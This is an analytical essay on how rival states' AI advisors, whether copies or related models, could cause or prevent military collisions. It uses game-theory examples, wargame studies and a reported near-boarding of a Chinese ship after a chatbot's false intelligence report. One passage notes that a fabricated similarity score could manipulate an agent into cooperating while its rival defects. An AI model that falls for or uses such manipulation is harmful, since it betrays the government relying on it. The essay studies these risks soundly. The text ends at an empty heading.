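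In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of 13 models that they faced the same model and gave them no way to communicate. In games that rewarded players only for choosing different actions, several small models came close to the worst possible result. In Chicken, most of the small models did about as well as the standard equilibrium, while the two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. Copies can therefore sometimes avoid a collision, but knowing that they face the same model isn't enough by itself.

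### When matching helps

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose both governments are tired of the standoff and are deciding whether to withdraw their ships overnight. Under the stag-hunt scoring from Kundu and colleagues, each side gets 5 points if both withdraw. A side that withdraws alone loses the reef and gets 0, and a side that stays gets 3 whatever its rival does.

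If p is now the chance that the rival withdraws, withdrawing gives 5p on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 3/5. Suppose p is exactly 3/5. If the sides choose independently, both fleets get home 36 per cent of the time and one side is stranded 48 per cent of the time. If one shared draw decides for both, they both withdraw 60 per cent of the time and neither is stranded, which raises each side's average from 3 to 4.2.

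Both leaders also have good reason to follow matched advice here. If both advisors recommend withdrawing, a leader gets 5 by following the advice and 3 by ignoring it. If both recommend staying, a leader gets 3 by following the advice and 0 by ignoring it. In Sinishaw and colleagues' tests, even two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, came fairly close to the best joint result in stag hunts. The danger of matched advice therefore depends on which game the governments are in, and they may disagree about that. For example, Ardia could see a chance for both to withdraw while Belland sees a contest over who gives way.

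### What can break the match

Different rates of pressing do little to prevent collisions if the same conditions set off both advisors. Ardia has a garrison to feed, Belland has a submarine nearby, and only Belland knows whether the radar signal was part of a drill. Their ministries have also given their advisors different instructions. Suppose that, as a result, Ardia's advisor recommends pressing on a third of mornings and Belland's on half, and that Belland's recommends it every time Ardia's does. The two sides then collide on one morning in 3, compared with one in 6 if the advice were independent.

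Different information can do more to keep the advice from matching. If both sides know that Belland's frigates are short of fuel, Ardia's advisor has a reason to recommend pressing and Belland's has a reason to recommend holding. The shortage then determines which side presses and which holds, as the mediator would. But if each advisor has a mistaken report that the other side is short of fuel, both will recommend pressing.

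The name of the country can change a model's advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested models that are now old, found them more likely to recommend threatening or using force when they advised the United States or Britain than when they advised China, India or Russia. If Washington and Beijing both used copies of such a model, they might avoid a collision because the model tended to advise Washington to escalate and Beijing to hold back. Beijing would probably not accept that arrangement if it noticed.

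Leaders can also reject the advice. If each independently rejects half of all recommendations to press, collisions fall to 1 in 12 with a shared draw and 1 in 36 without one, so matching advice still triples the risk. Seeing the other side's move in time helps more. If Ardia's satellites spot the frigates entering the channel, the destroyers can turn back. Matching advice is therefore most dangerous when moves are hidden or hard to reverse, as with submarines and cyberattacks.

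### The same words and the same effect

Suppose both advisors recommend that their governments "show resolve". Ardia might do this by sending destroyers through the channel, and Belland by leaving its frigates on their usual patrol line and issuing a stern statement. Both governments have followed the same advice, but only Ardia has pressed ahead. Two ships already heading for the same channel, however, will collide if both sides follow their advisors' cautious-sounding recommendation that ships "maintain their present course".

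Friendly wording can also accompany a hostile move. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the United States, offered dialogue in the same round in which it chose a coercive action. A test for matching advice would therefore have to compare the moves the advice leads to, such as which ships go where and when. Comparing the text alone could miss a dangerous match or report a harmless one.

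## The view that related models make rivals easier to predict

In the reef crisis, matching advice was most dangerous when neither government knew the advice matched. Suppose Ardia's ministry learns that Belland's advisor has the same base model as its own. The ministry can then ask its own system what Belland's advisor is probably telling the prime minister. In the stabilising view, this would reduce a major cause of war, which is governments misjudging how far a rival will go.

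### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War kills people and costs money on both sides. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they would do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops rational leaders from reaching such a deal and considers two answers convincing. One is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side would later have reason to break it. The other is that each government has hidden information about its forces and its willingness to fight, and has reasons to mislead its rival about them.

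If states had no reason to mislead each other, they could simply say what they would do. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. A credible answer might have spared the Germans a world war. But a government that would give way can win concessions by claiming it will fight, and one that would fight may hide its strength so that its rival doesn't prepare.

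A related model could help a state predict its rival because the model's answers don't come from the rival. Belland's prime minister can lie to Ardia's ambassador, but Belland has no control over the copy running in Ardia's ministry.

### What Ardia could learn from its own copy

Some wars begin because both sides expect to win. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both sides $80. Suppose instead that both states consult related models, and the models give each side a 50 per cent chance of winning. Each state then expects only $30 from war, so both prefer an even split to fighting.

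The two sides' estimates have to be compatible, but they don't have to be right. If both sides believe that Ardia has a 70 per cent chance of winning, Ardia expects $50 from war and Belland $10, which leaves $40 to bargain over. But if each ministry asks how its own navy would win, and the model gives each an encouraging 80 per cent, both expect $60 from war and there is no deal.

Fearon distinguishes between disagreements that come from secrets and those that arise because analysts with the same facts can't cope with a complex problem. Related advisors would probably help more with the second kind, since they give two staffs a similar way of analysing facts but not the same facts.

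Ardia can still learn something about Belland's secrets indirectly. It could run its copy many times in the role of Belland's advisor, with instructions stating in half the runs that Belland's government could easily bear a war, and in the other half that a war would ruin it. Suppose the copy recommends sending a fourth frigate in 80 per cent of the runs where war is bearable and 20 per cent of those where it is ruinous. If Belland's advisor behaves the same way and the prime minister follows its advice, a fourth frigate suggests that Belland is willing to fight and its absence suggests the opposite, with either inference right 80 per cent of the time.

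### A bargain over the reef

Fearon uses a simple model in which one state takes what it wants and the other either accepts or goes to war. Suppose the reef and its waters are worth 1 in total and each side has a 0.5 chance of winning a war. War costs Ardia 0.1, so Ardia expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting. Belland is either tough, with a war cost of 0.05, or weak, with a cost of 0.25. A tough Belland therefore expects 0.45 from war and a weak one 0.25. Ardia knows all these numbers but not whether Belland is tough or weak.

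A tough Belland accepts any deal that leaves it at least 0.45, so Ardia can demand up to 0.55 without a war. A weak Belland accepts demands up to 0.75. A tough Belland would fight over any demand between the two, and a weak one would have accepted more, so Ardia's best demand is either 0.55 or 0.75.

If Belland is equally likely to be tough or weak, demanding 0.55 gives Ardia 0.55 for certain. Demanding 0.75 gives it 0.75 half the time and a war worth 0.4 half the time:

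0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575

Ardia demands 0.75, and war follows half the time, although a tough Belland and Ardia would both have preferred an even split.

If the signal indicates a tough Belland, the chance that Belland is tough rises to 80 per cent. Demanding 0.75 is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.47, so Ardia demands 0.55 and there is peace. If the signal indicates a weak Belland, demanding 0.75 is worth 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68, so Ardia demands 0.75 and has a 20 per cent chance of war. The signal indicates weakness half the time, so the overall risk of war is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the signal.

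Both governments gain on average. Ardia's result rises from 0.575 to 0.615 and Belland's from 0.35 to 0.37, because they fight less often.

### When the same signal creates a risk of war

Suppose instead that Belland has a 60 per cent chance of being tough. Without a signal, demanding 0.75 gives Ardia an expected 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54. That is slightly less than the 0.55 it is certain to get from the smaller demand, so it makes the smaller demand and there is never a war.

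The signal can change Ardia's demand. It indicates weakness when Belland is weak and the signal is right (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), and when Belland is tough and the signal is wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). Belland is therefore tough in about 27 per cent of the cases where the signal indicates weakness (0.12/0.44). Demanding 0.75 in those cases is worth about 0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.4, or roughly 0.65, so Ardia demands it. War breaks out whenever Belland is tough and the signal is wrong, which is 12 per cent of the time. If the signal indicates toughness, Belland is tough in about 86 per cent of cases (0.48/0.56), and Ardia still demands 0.55.

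The signal that earlier cut the risk of war from 50 per cent to 10 per cent now raises it from zero to 12 per cent. Ardia would still want the signal, because Ardia's average result rises from 0.55 to about 0.60, while Belland's falls from 0.45 to about 0.39.

Ardia makes the larger demand whenever it puts the chance of a tough Belland below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. This gives the following risks of war for signals of different quality:

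| Accuracy of the signal | Risk of war if Belland is tough 50% of the time | Risk of war if Belland is tough 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 50% | 0% |
| 55% | 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% | 24% |
| 80% | 10% | 12% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, a signal barely better than a coin toss raises the risk most, because it is just accurate enough for Ardia to make the larger demand. More accuracy then reduces the risk, but only a perfect signal brings it back to zero. The case for stabilisation is therefore strongest when a government would otherwise have demanded too much and the prediction is very accurate.

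Once Ardia acts on the signal, every remaining war comes from a misreading. This fits the political scientist Erik Gartzke's argument in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin landed on heads. If he is right, better prediction could make wars rarer, but the wars that nobody predicted would still happen.

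### Cooperating because the other side is similar

So far Ardia has used its copy only to estimate what Belland will do. A stronger claim is that agents can cooperate because they are similar, even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would ordinarily do better by betraying the other.

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a test of this idea on twenty of his friends. Each had to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen other players. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

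Hofstadter argued that valid reasoning leads everyone to the same answer, just as everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. He concluded that perfect reasoners would either all cooperate or all defect, and that each should prefer to cooperate. He called people who reason this way, and who count on each other to do so, superrational. When 20 of his friends played for money, 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to print that he had defected.

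Superrationality requires that both sides reason alike, that this reasoning alone determines what they do, and that each relies on the other to recognise this. Two copies of a model come much closer to reasoning alike than Hofstadter's friends did, but the governments they advise don't, because leaders can still overrule matching advice. Hofstadter described "reverberant doubt", in which a slight worry that someone else might waver grows because everyone realises the others have the same worry. A cabinet has good reason for such a worry if it can't see what instructions its rival has given its AI advisor.

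Models differ in whether they act in line with the superrationality argument. Kundu and colleagues also tested their similarity scores in a one-off prisoner's dilemma with nine models. Six always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent, often with the reasoning that it could not control a separate player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all above that. A ministry would need to know which kind of model its rival had before it relied on superrationality.

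### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, shows how players can cooperate without this kind of trust. Each player submits a program that will choose its move, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the player who switched would get at most $1 instead of $3, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome in which no player gets less than the others could force on it.

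The proof requires that each program can read the other's code and that the program being read makes the decision. Neither condition holds when a government keeps its AI advisor secret and a person makes the decision. Belland won't show Ardia its advisor's code and instructions, and even if it did, the prime minister could still order something else.

Requiring identical text is also fragile, because a single extra character in one program would turn cooperation into defection. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.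 In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a wider family of programs that run their opponents and so respond the same way to any two that act alike. Advisors could then differ in small ways and still cooperate, but Ardia would need Belland's actual program to run it.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) requires much less openness. Each agent receives only one number, which measures how differently the two agents make this decision. In one of the paper's examples, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Each side sets a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1,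 drawn separately for each agent.

If Ardia and Belland both set a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the report never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and each side gets 3. If Ardia cheats a little by lowering its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Ardia's agent then defects when the error is above 0.8, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and Belland's defects when it is above 0.9, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Ardia gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from Belland's, so it ends up with 2.9. It does worse by cheating because the lower threshold also makes its agent measurably different from Belland's.

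This result depends on a credible measurement of how the two agents will decide, and on the agents acting on that measurement without being overruled. A government could conceivably accept an outside inspector who reports only one number. A leader would find it much harder to promise never to overrule an advisor.

Similarity also doesn't produce cooperation by default. In the same paper, the researchers trained pairs of agents against each other in a more complex version of the dilemma. All 26 runs without preparation ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each agent to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, and 26 of those runs ended in partial cooperation. Two governments that happened to buy related models would be closer to the unprepared agents.

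An inspector's similarity score could also be misleading. Kundu and colleagues found that models shown another model's reasoning could rate that model as much more similar to themselves than its answers on a hard knowledge test justified. They also warn that someone could manipulate agents with a fabricated similarity score. If Belland persuaded Ardia's advisor that their systems were nearly identical, Belland could defect while Ardia cooperated.

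### Ignored advice, hidden instructions and bluffing

Using a copy only for prediction requires none of this machinery, but Belland's advice must have some bearing on what Belland does. Suppose the prime minister follows the advisor only half the time and otherwise decides about the frigate for reasons unrelated to willingness to fight. The signal's accuracy then falls from 80 per cent to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50, or 65 per cent. If Belland is equally likely to be tough or weak, the risk of war is 17.5 per cent, still far below 50 per cent. If it is tough 60 per cent of the time, the risk rises from 12 per cent to 21 per cent.

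Ardia's analysts can also reasonably adjust for the prime minister's habits if they have a long record to study, but a severe crisis may have no close precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the strategist Kenneth Payne on the Cuban Missile Crisis, where an AI programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. If leaders depart from machine advice in such crises, a copy of their AI advisor will be least accurate at predicting their decisions in the situations where accuracy is most important.

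Hidden instructions are a harder problem. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy needs the same base model, numerical compression, surrounding software and prompts. Ardia might obtain the base model, if the two systems share one, but Belland will keep its prompts and intelligence reports secret. Ardia could run its copy under a hundred plausible sets of instructions. If 90 of them lead to the same recommendation, the secret wording probably makes little difference. If the recommendations split evenly, Ardia learns not to trust the prediction. This method works less well when Ardia hasn't thought of a decisive fact. If none of the hundred sets includes Belland's submarine, for example, their agreement is very weak evidence of what Belland's system will recommend.

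Belland may also change its behaviour once it knows that Ardia is predicting it. A weak Belland gets 0.25 if Ardia recognises its weakness and 0.45 if Ardia thinks it is tough. While Ardia trusts the signal, a weak Belland gains 0.2, minus the cost of sending the ship, if it sends the fourth frigate whatever its advisor recommends. This is the incentive to mislead that Fearon describes, applied to a ship rather than an ambassador's words. If the frigate costs almost nothing to send, a weak Belland should always send it. Ardia then learns nothing from seeing it, and with even odds that Belland is tough, the risk of war returns to 50 per cent.

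Ardia could respond by adding to its copy's instructions that Belland knows about the prediction. Belland could anticipate that too, and this guessing has no obvious end. The prediction is more reliable if Belland doesn't know about it, or if it is based on a signal that is expensive to fake, such as moving an army. But secrecy rules out the stronger form of cooperation, which requires both sides to know they are alike.

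Even perfect prediction would not solve Fearon's commitment problem. Suppose Ardia knows exactly what Belland would accept today but expects Belland to grow stronger and reopen the dispute in five years. A good copy of Belland's advisor might make matters worse by confirming that the advisor will recommend reopening it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's article to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that commitment problems contribute even more than hidden information to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

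### What applies to governments and what is extrapolation

Fearon's argument was about states, and hidden resolve is a plausible cause of war whether or not anyone uses AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also directly concerns rival governments when it suggests that leaders could ask their own AI how a rival would respond. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments might not start a preventive war if they were merely more confident that an America with very powerful AI would not trample them. That is a case for reassuring a rival by reducing its uncertainty, though not through related advisors.

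The bargaining example adds two invented assumptions to Fearon's model, the 80 per cent accuracy and the link from a copy's recommendations to Belland's willingness to fight. Intelligence agencies could test both against past crises by checking whether a related model predicted a government's moves better than their own analysts did.

The cooperation results apply less directly to governments. Hofstadter complained that the United States and the Soviet Union were blind to how symmetrical their positions were, but he was writing about people. Cooper and colleagues say program games can model "mutually transparent institutions", but a defence ministry in a crisis is not transparent to its rival. Tennenholtz's programs and the agents in the 2023 paper choose the moves themselves. Applying these results to Ardia and Belland requires assuming that both leaders would commit to following their advisors'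 decisions and let the other side verify that commitment.

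## The view that human leaders and institutions decide the outcome

Few leaders are likely to promise to always follow an AI advisor, because voters and generals would still blame them for a lost ship. People who hold the third view add that advice passes through staffs, rival ministries, party politics and the leader's own aims before it becomes an order. They therefore expect the interaction between two AI systems to matter less than the other two views suggest.

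The reef crisis fits this view. Ardia's president rejected part of the top-ranked advice, while Belland's prime minister, who faced an election, accepted all of it. If the two leaders had swapped places, the same advice could have put Ardia's strike aircraft on alert and kept Belland's submarine at home.

### Advice as staff work

Leo Keay, who studies American nuclear strategy, argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest article for the London defence institute RUSI, that leaders advised by AI would still have to choose what to do in a crisis. He expects governments to use many specialised models. One might map escalation ladders, another might estimate military effectiveness, and a third might model how the rival sees things. National security staffs already combine different kinds of expertise in this way, so Keay thinks AI would mainly change the scale and speed of the work. The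 models would give leaders a set of possible routes through the crisis, with the drawbacks and risks of each.

Keay accepts that models in recent simulations at King's College London tended to use nuclear weapons against each other, but he thinks such abstract contests offer limited insight into real crises. In his own work, he gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran it hundreds of times through scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose the regional war, not when its state was collapsing, and their use was usually limited. His exercises with people produced similar results. But much of his evidence also comes from simulations, and his statement that human judgment "must remain central" is a recommendation that a leader in a hurry may not follow.

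*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that a system trained on past deployments would treat an extra surveillance flight during a crisis as routine, because states often send such flights and war rarely follows. This is plausible for software trained on a complete record of deployments, but a language model learns from histories and news reports, which probably give more space to crises that ended badly.

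The response-ratio model gives a rough estimate of how much human filtering it takes to stop a feedback spiral. In the earlier example, both governments meant to respond at a ratio of 0.95, but their advisors' readings were 10 per cent too high, which raised the ratio to 1.045. Suppose each leader now averages the advisor's reading with an accurate one from human staff, and both standing grievances are 1.

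| Weight on the advisor's reading | Response ratio | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 20 |
| 25% | 0.974 | 38 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 400 |
| 75% | 1.021 | Never settles |
| 100% | 1.045 | Never settles |

The exchange settles as long as the advisor's reading gets less than about 53 per cent of the weight. By keeping the weight below that level, leaders can prevent a runaway spiral without noticing any particular error, which supports the third view. But at a weight of 50 per cent, the crisis settles at twenty times the level that the two policies alone would have produced. The calculation also assumes that the staff's reading is independent of the AI, which is no longer true if the staff use the same system to prepare it.

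### Experts in wargames

The CSIS researchers tested their view in two tabletop exercises in 2023. The 29 participants, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group's briefing described how far Purple had built AI into its national security institutions, while the other group knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. Purple followed a script that began with a standoff, moved to a missile launch that killed four Green advisers, and ended with attacks on airfields, ports and early-warning radars in Green itself.

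The study describes no AI tool for the players to consult. It tested how people respond to the AI they think a rival has, but could not test how two governments with AI advisors react to each other.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and over 60 per cent of each group mixed different kinds, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The groups did not differ significantly in how forceful these responses were or, later, in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed only in the third round, when the players who didn't know how Purple used its AI chose a stronger conventional attack, which they called "escalating to de-escalate", while the other group kept to limited strikes.

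CSIS takes the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory, but the study had only 29 players. If 30 per cent of people given one briefing and 70 per cent of people given the other would choose a forceful response, a study with 14 or 15 players in each group would miss even a difference that large roughly half the time. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. The researchers report at least six comparisons, and if the briefing had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. The researchers ask for more observations and more players from outside the United States.

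If the third-round difference is real, it complicates the third view, because people made every decision but their ignorance about the rival's AI changed how hard they struck. In the first round, the same group wanted extra surveillance to find out how Purple was using AI, and some players worried that Purple would respond by deploying forces. In that case, people would have started a feedback spiral because of AI, but without any advice from it.

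*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, where Jacquelyn Schneider runs a wargaming programme. In the game, 214 experts in 48 teams played American officials during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Only the American side had AI, and it was a weapon that could fire by itself, not an advisor. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, varied how well its crew had been trained, and asked the teams for rules on its use. In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had recommended, and it misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats. The teams then faced a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

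China's attitude affected what the teams did next, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect on their choices in the first move. This supports the idea that a rival's aims matter more than the quality of anyone's technology. The result is less reassuring about human supervision, since the experts' choices did not measurably change when they heard that the weapon was inaccurate.

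The researchers also had three OpenAI models, all now old, simulate teams of officials in the same scenario. They wrote that the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". Describing the officials as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. If Ardia asked a model like these to play Belland's prime minister, Ardia would therefore learn little about how the real prime minister would treat the advice. Newer models may play different characters better.

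A 2020 report from RAND, an American research organisation, gives less support to the third view. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame with military systems that could act autonomously. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. People made choices throughout, including the choice to give machines more freedom to act. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. The report's summary does not separate the effect of one side's systems from the effect of both sides' systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation that discusses RAND's game, concludes that states must prepare for machines that deter people and one another.

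None of these results comes from two governments that each had an AI advisor. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, is to give AI systems the same role in wargames as in real decision-making, and to run enough games for proper statistics. Such games would test the third view much more directly if both sides had AI advisors and could choose freely.

### The Chinese ship

The best-known real case also involves AI on one side only. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. Their account relies on four unnamed sources.

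The incident began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* instead reports that the analyst supplied both kinds of material. The difference matters because an analyst who let the chatbot find the material might never have seen the evidence behind its answer.

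The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites two of CNN's sources as saying that military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly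 Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

All of these versions repeat CNN's reporting, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN's questions, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is an unnamed source's judgment about how China would have responded. A boarding would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but Beijing might not have escalated further.

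People have also made this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993, American officials said a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none.

The important fact for the third view is that people stopped the boarding. The chatbot's error did not lead to an attack because someone with the power to call off the operation looked at the evidence first. But the error had already got past the analyst, the people who distributed the report and the commanders who planned the operation. None of the accounts explains what prompted the closer look. If a required procedure caught the mistake, it may catch the next one, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the outcome owed a good deal to luck.

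Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a similar, earlier fear that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information. But in CNN's account, the assistant introduced the error itself.

Institutions can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. Early in the same war, a missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, and many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed people instead. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also recalls that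 by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs, because the profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. If institutions decide how a crisis ends, the outcome depends partly on whether they still employ people who can verify intelligence.

### What makes a human check real

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found in January that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They rely on the model's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Princeton researchers reported in a February paper that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people false confidence in their existing beliefs. Ardia's duty officer,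 who half expected an attack before asking the advisor about one, would be especially vulnerable to this.

A person's approval is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. The ship incident suggests that an effective check needs time, independent evidence, someone with the authority to stop the operation, and knowledge that AI produced the text. A rival that acts quickly can weaken all of these conditions.

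Suppose an officer who examines a false report has a 30 per cent chance of finding the error in each hour. Over six hours, the chance rises to 88 per cent. A cargo ship moves slowly and can't easily hide, so the Americans could have followed it while they checked, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that China was trying to reach it first. But if Belland's frigates can close the channel to the reef in an hour, Ardia's officer has only that hour to check. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and veteran intelligence officials said it already increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, even when no rival is about to act.

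Evidence is independent if it doesn't come from the AI output that the officer is checking. Suppose one suspicious ship in 100 carries nuclear components, and analysts' reports flag 90 per cent of those ships and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. A flagged ship then has only a 15 per cent chance of carrying components. A second report of the same quality, from an analyst with different evidence, would raise this to about 77 per cent. If both reports rely on the same chatbot answer, the chance is still 15 per cent, but the second report looks like confirmation to a commander. A staff under pressure will find it quicker to ask the same system again than to wait for a patrol aircraft's photographs.

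Someone must also be able to halt the operation and be willing to take the blame if that proves to be a mistake. Wrongly stopping a boarding lets one ship go, but wrongly stopping the response to a real attack may lose a fleet, and officers will fear that more when a rival can strike quickly. A government might therefore approve some responses in advance, which leaves the officer on duty with nothing to veto. A participant in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop also feared that junior staff might hesitate to contradict a system their superiors trust.

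The analyst's second use of AI hid the first by making the chatbot's answer look like any other intelligence report. A label could have warned readers earlier and would have taken very little effort. But American officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it, and that different parts of the military use different tools under different standards. Labels will also become less useful as AI spreads. If nearly every report carries one, an officer with ten minutes can't tell which reports most need checking, and the Wharton finding suggests that some people will trust the text anyway.

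Even a successful check may come too late to keep the rival from reacting. Suppose Belland's satellites photograph Ardia's aircraft as they take off, and Ardia's officers discover ten minutes later that the report behind the mission was false. The aircraft turn back, but Belland's advisor has data on the launch and none on the false report. Its briefing to the prime minister may describe the flight as a rehearsal for an attack.

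## Whether rival states' advisors would be alike

Whether Ardia's own advisor would have described that flight as a rehearsal for an attack depends on how similar the two systems are. The fear of mirrored advice and the hope of predicting a rival both depend on that similarity, but two advisors can be alike in some respects and very different in others.

An advisor's effect on a government comes from four layers. The base model and its training data supply most of the system's knowledge. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and, in a military version, use a service's vocabulary and procedures. The ministry then adds its own instructions and secret data, such as the position of Belland's submarine. Finally, officers and ministers interpret the output according to their doctrine, their shared beliefs about how force and threats work. If Ardia and Belland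 both downloaded the same model from the internet, they would share only the base model and the developer's later training.

### Routes to a shared lineage

An AI model's lineage is the base model, training data and other models' outputs that developers used to make it. Rival states' advisors would share a lineage most directly if both were built from the same open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it.

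People in China and the United States have both adapted Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, for military use, though they started from different generations of it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had retrained a version of Llama to make ChatBIT, a tool intended for intelligence work and operational decisions. Meta replied that its terms banned military use and that the version was outdated. Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies, and the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a military version of a newer model. Neither product is known to have advised a leader in a crisis.

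A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it released versions of Llama and the Chinese model Qwen that it had retrained on answers from its own R1 model. That same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models without permission. Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers in February 2026. Outsiders can't check how much of the American companies' output, if any, shaped the finished Chinese models.

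Developers who never use each other's models still train on much of the same public text. This overlap is smaller across languages. Japanese Wikipedia, for example, has articles on the pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombings, and English Wikipedia has no equivalents.

### Shared mistakes

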